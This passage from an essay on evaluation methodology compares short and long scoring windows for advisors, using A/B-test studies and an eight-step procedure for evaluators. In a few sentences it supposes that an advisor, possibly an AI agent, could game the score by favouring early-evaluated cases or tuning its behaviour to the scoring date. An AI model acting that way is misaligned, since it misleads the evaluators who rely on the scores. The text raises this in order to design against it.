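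Suppose many factories have tried A's and B's advice, starting at different times. The profit-only index predicts an average lead of 144 for A across all the factories. For those that have already reached month 24, it predicted a lead of 140 for A, but B actually led by 150. With a weight of 1, the corrected estimate of A's lead is −150 + (144 − 140) = −146, which puts B ahead by 146.

The correction works only if the early starters are typical of everyone, so the estimate will be wrong if the advice affects later starters differently. It also needs enough late results. In one of Chen's tests with 30,000 people and few purchases, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 85% of the time. An advisor could also exploit the correction by giving better advice to the early starters, if it knew that the evaluator would use only their results.

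### The case for short windows

Short windows let people test more ideas. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix in which random groups of members saw different recommendation systems. It reports that predictions from the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as results after 63 days about 95% of the time.

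That figure makes the predictions look better than they were. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so an evaluator who always said "no effect" would have been right that often. The 14-day predictions showed no effect 86.5% of the time, so they must have disagreed with the 63-day results in at least 7.5% of cases. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average. The early predictions identified only 65% of the changes that succeeded at 63 days, but no change they predicted would succeed turned out to be significantly harmful.

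Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra speed is worth the missed successes. Two-week tests would require about 53% more experiments to find as many good changes as two-month tests, but the shorter duration frees up far more capacity than that. Their argument assumes that new experiments cost little and that the company has enough good ideas to test.

Reversals may also be less common than the cases in earlier sections suggest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts weren't very worried that a change that helped in the short run would prove harmful later. They thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make more interesting stories. They often found it hard to improve on the simplest predictor, the early value of the same measure.

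The experts named exceptions, including changes to prices, content quality, and how aggressively games charge players. When Facebook removed some of its protections against low-quality posts for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks but up at three months.

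Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce, and companies tend to stop experiments early when the results look very good or very bad. The experts were also mostly comparing a change with no change, but two changes can swap ranks even if both help throughout. At Pinterest, one change raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. A second change with a steady 4% gain would have ranked below it at first and above it later.

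Short windows also keep out noise from unrelated events. Suppose an advisor's plan gains 50 in the first three months and nothing afterwards, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each month's result. The gain is 2.9 times the noise after three months but only about equal to it after two years, so waiting would make a good advisor harder to recognise.

Longer windows can reduce noise when results keep accumulating. Esteva de la Rosa and Deshmukh (2026), in *Ex Ante Estimation of Payable Relief and Compensation Timing for Supplier Selection*, ranked suppliers by how much of a buyer's debt to them could be cancelled against other companies' invoices. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.526 over a week to 0.638 over a quarter and 0.681 over a year. But fewer of the original trading relationships lasted through the longer windows, so the annual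 comparison covered a smaller part of the business.

Responsibility is also easier to assign in a short window. If the factory's owner restarts maintenance in month 9, A's later results partly reflect that decision. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same difficulty in long experiments, where companies keep updating the product they are testing. An advisor shouldn't be blamed or credited for what a later manager does.

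### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator could combine these methods as follows.

1. Decide how far ahead the results matter to the person receiving the advice, and write this down before seeing any scores. This step rests on argument, since no experiment can say how much a factory should care about its second year.

2. List the ways in which the advice could cause late gains or losses, and measure their early signs. For the factory, these include the condition of the machines and what the staff have learned. The evidence is good for code, where tests of earlier features revealed most of the problems that agents later inherited. It is weaker for advice on health or careers.

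3. Assign cases to advisors at random, and start them on many different dates. Random assignment is well established, and the air-pollution forecasts show why the start date matters. XGBoost looked better than a simple rule in a single test year, but García Crespi and colleagues found that it failed to beat that rule at one day ahead in 34 of 47 monthly tests.

4. Publish the whole curve, with error bars on the gap between advisors. Use the strict test only to support a claim that one advisor is better on every date, and otherwise fix the weights in advance. The tests rest on proofs and simulations.

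5. Check whether advisors respond to the scoring date by giving random halves of them different dates, as in the test proposed in the first section. The evidence so far comes from time limits on work, and applying it to scoring dates is an extension by argument.

6. If advisors do respond to the date, draw it at random, add an independent closing value, or do both. The evaluator can set the closing value to capture most of the late effects and use the random date to limit what an advisor gains from its errors. The case for this step is mathematical.

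7. Follow a random sample of cases to the end, and use their results to correct the early scores. This step has the best evidence behind it. Chen's tests support the correction when the sample is random and large enough, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment. Even a few can show whether the early ranking holds.

8. Shorten the window if the sample keeps giving the same order, and check again whenever the advisors change or start training on the score. One workshop participant described how this can go wrong. A company might find that activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60, and then send users a notification every 7 days. The early measure would rise, but the old relationship would no longer hold.
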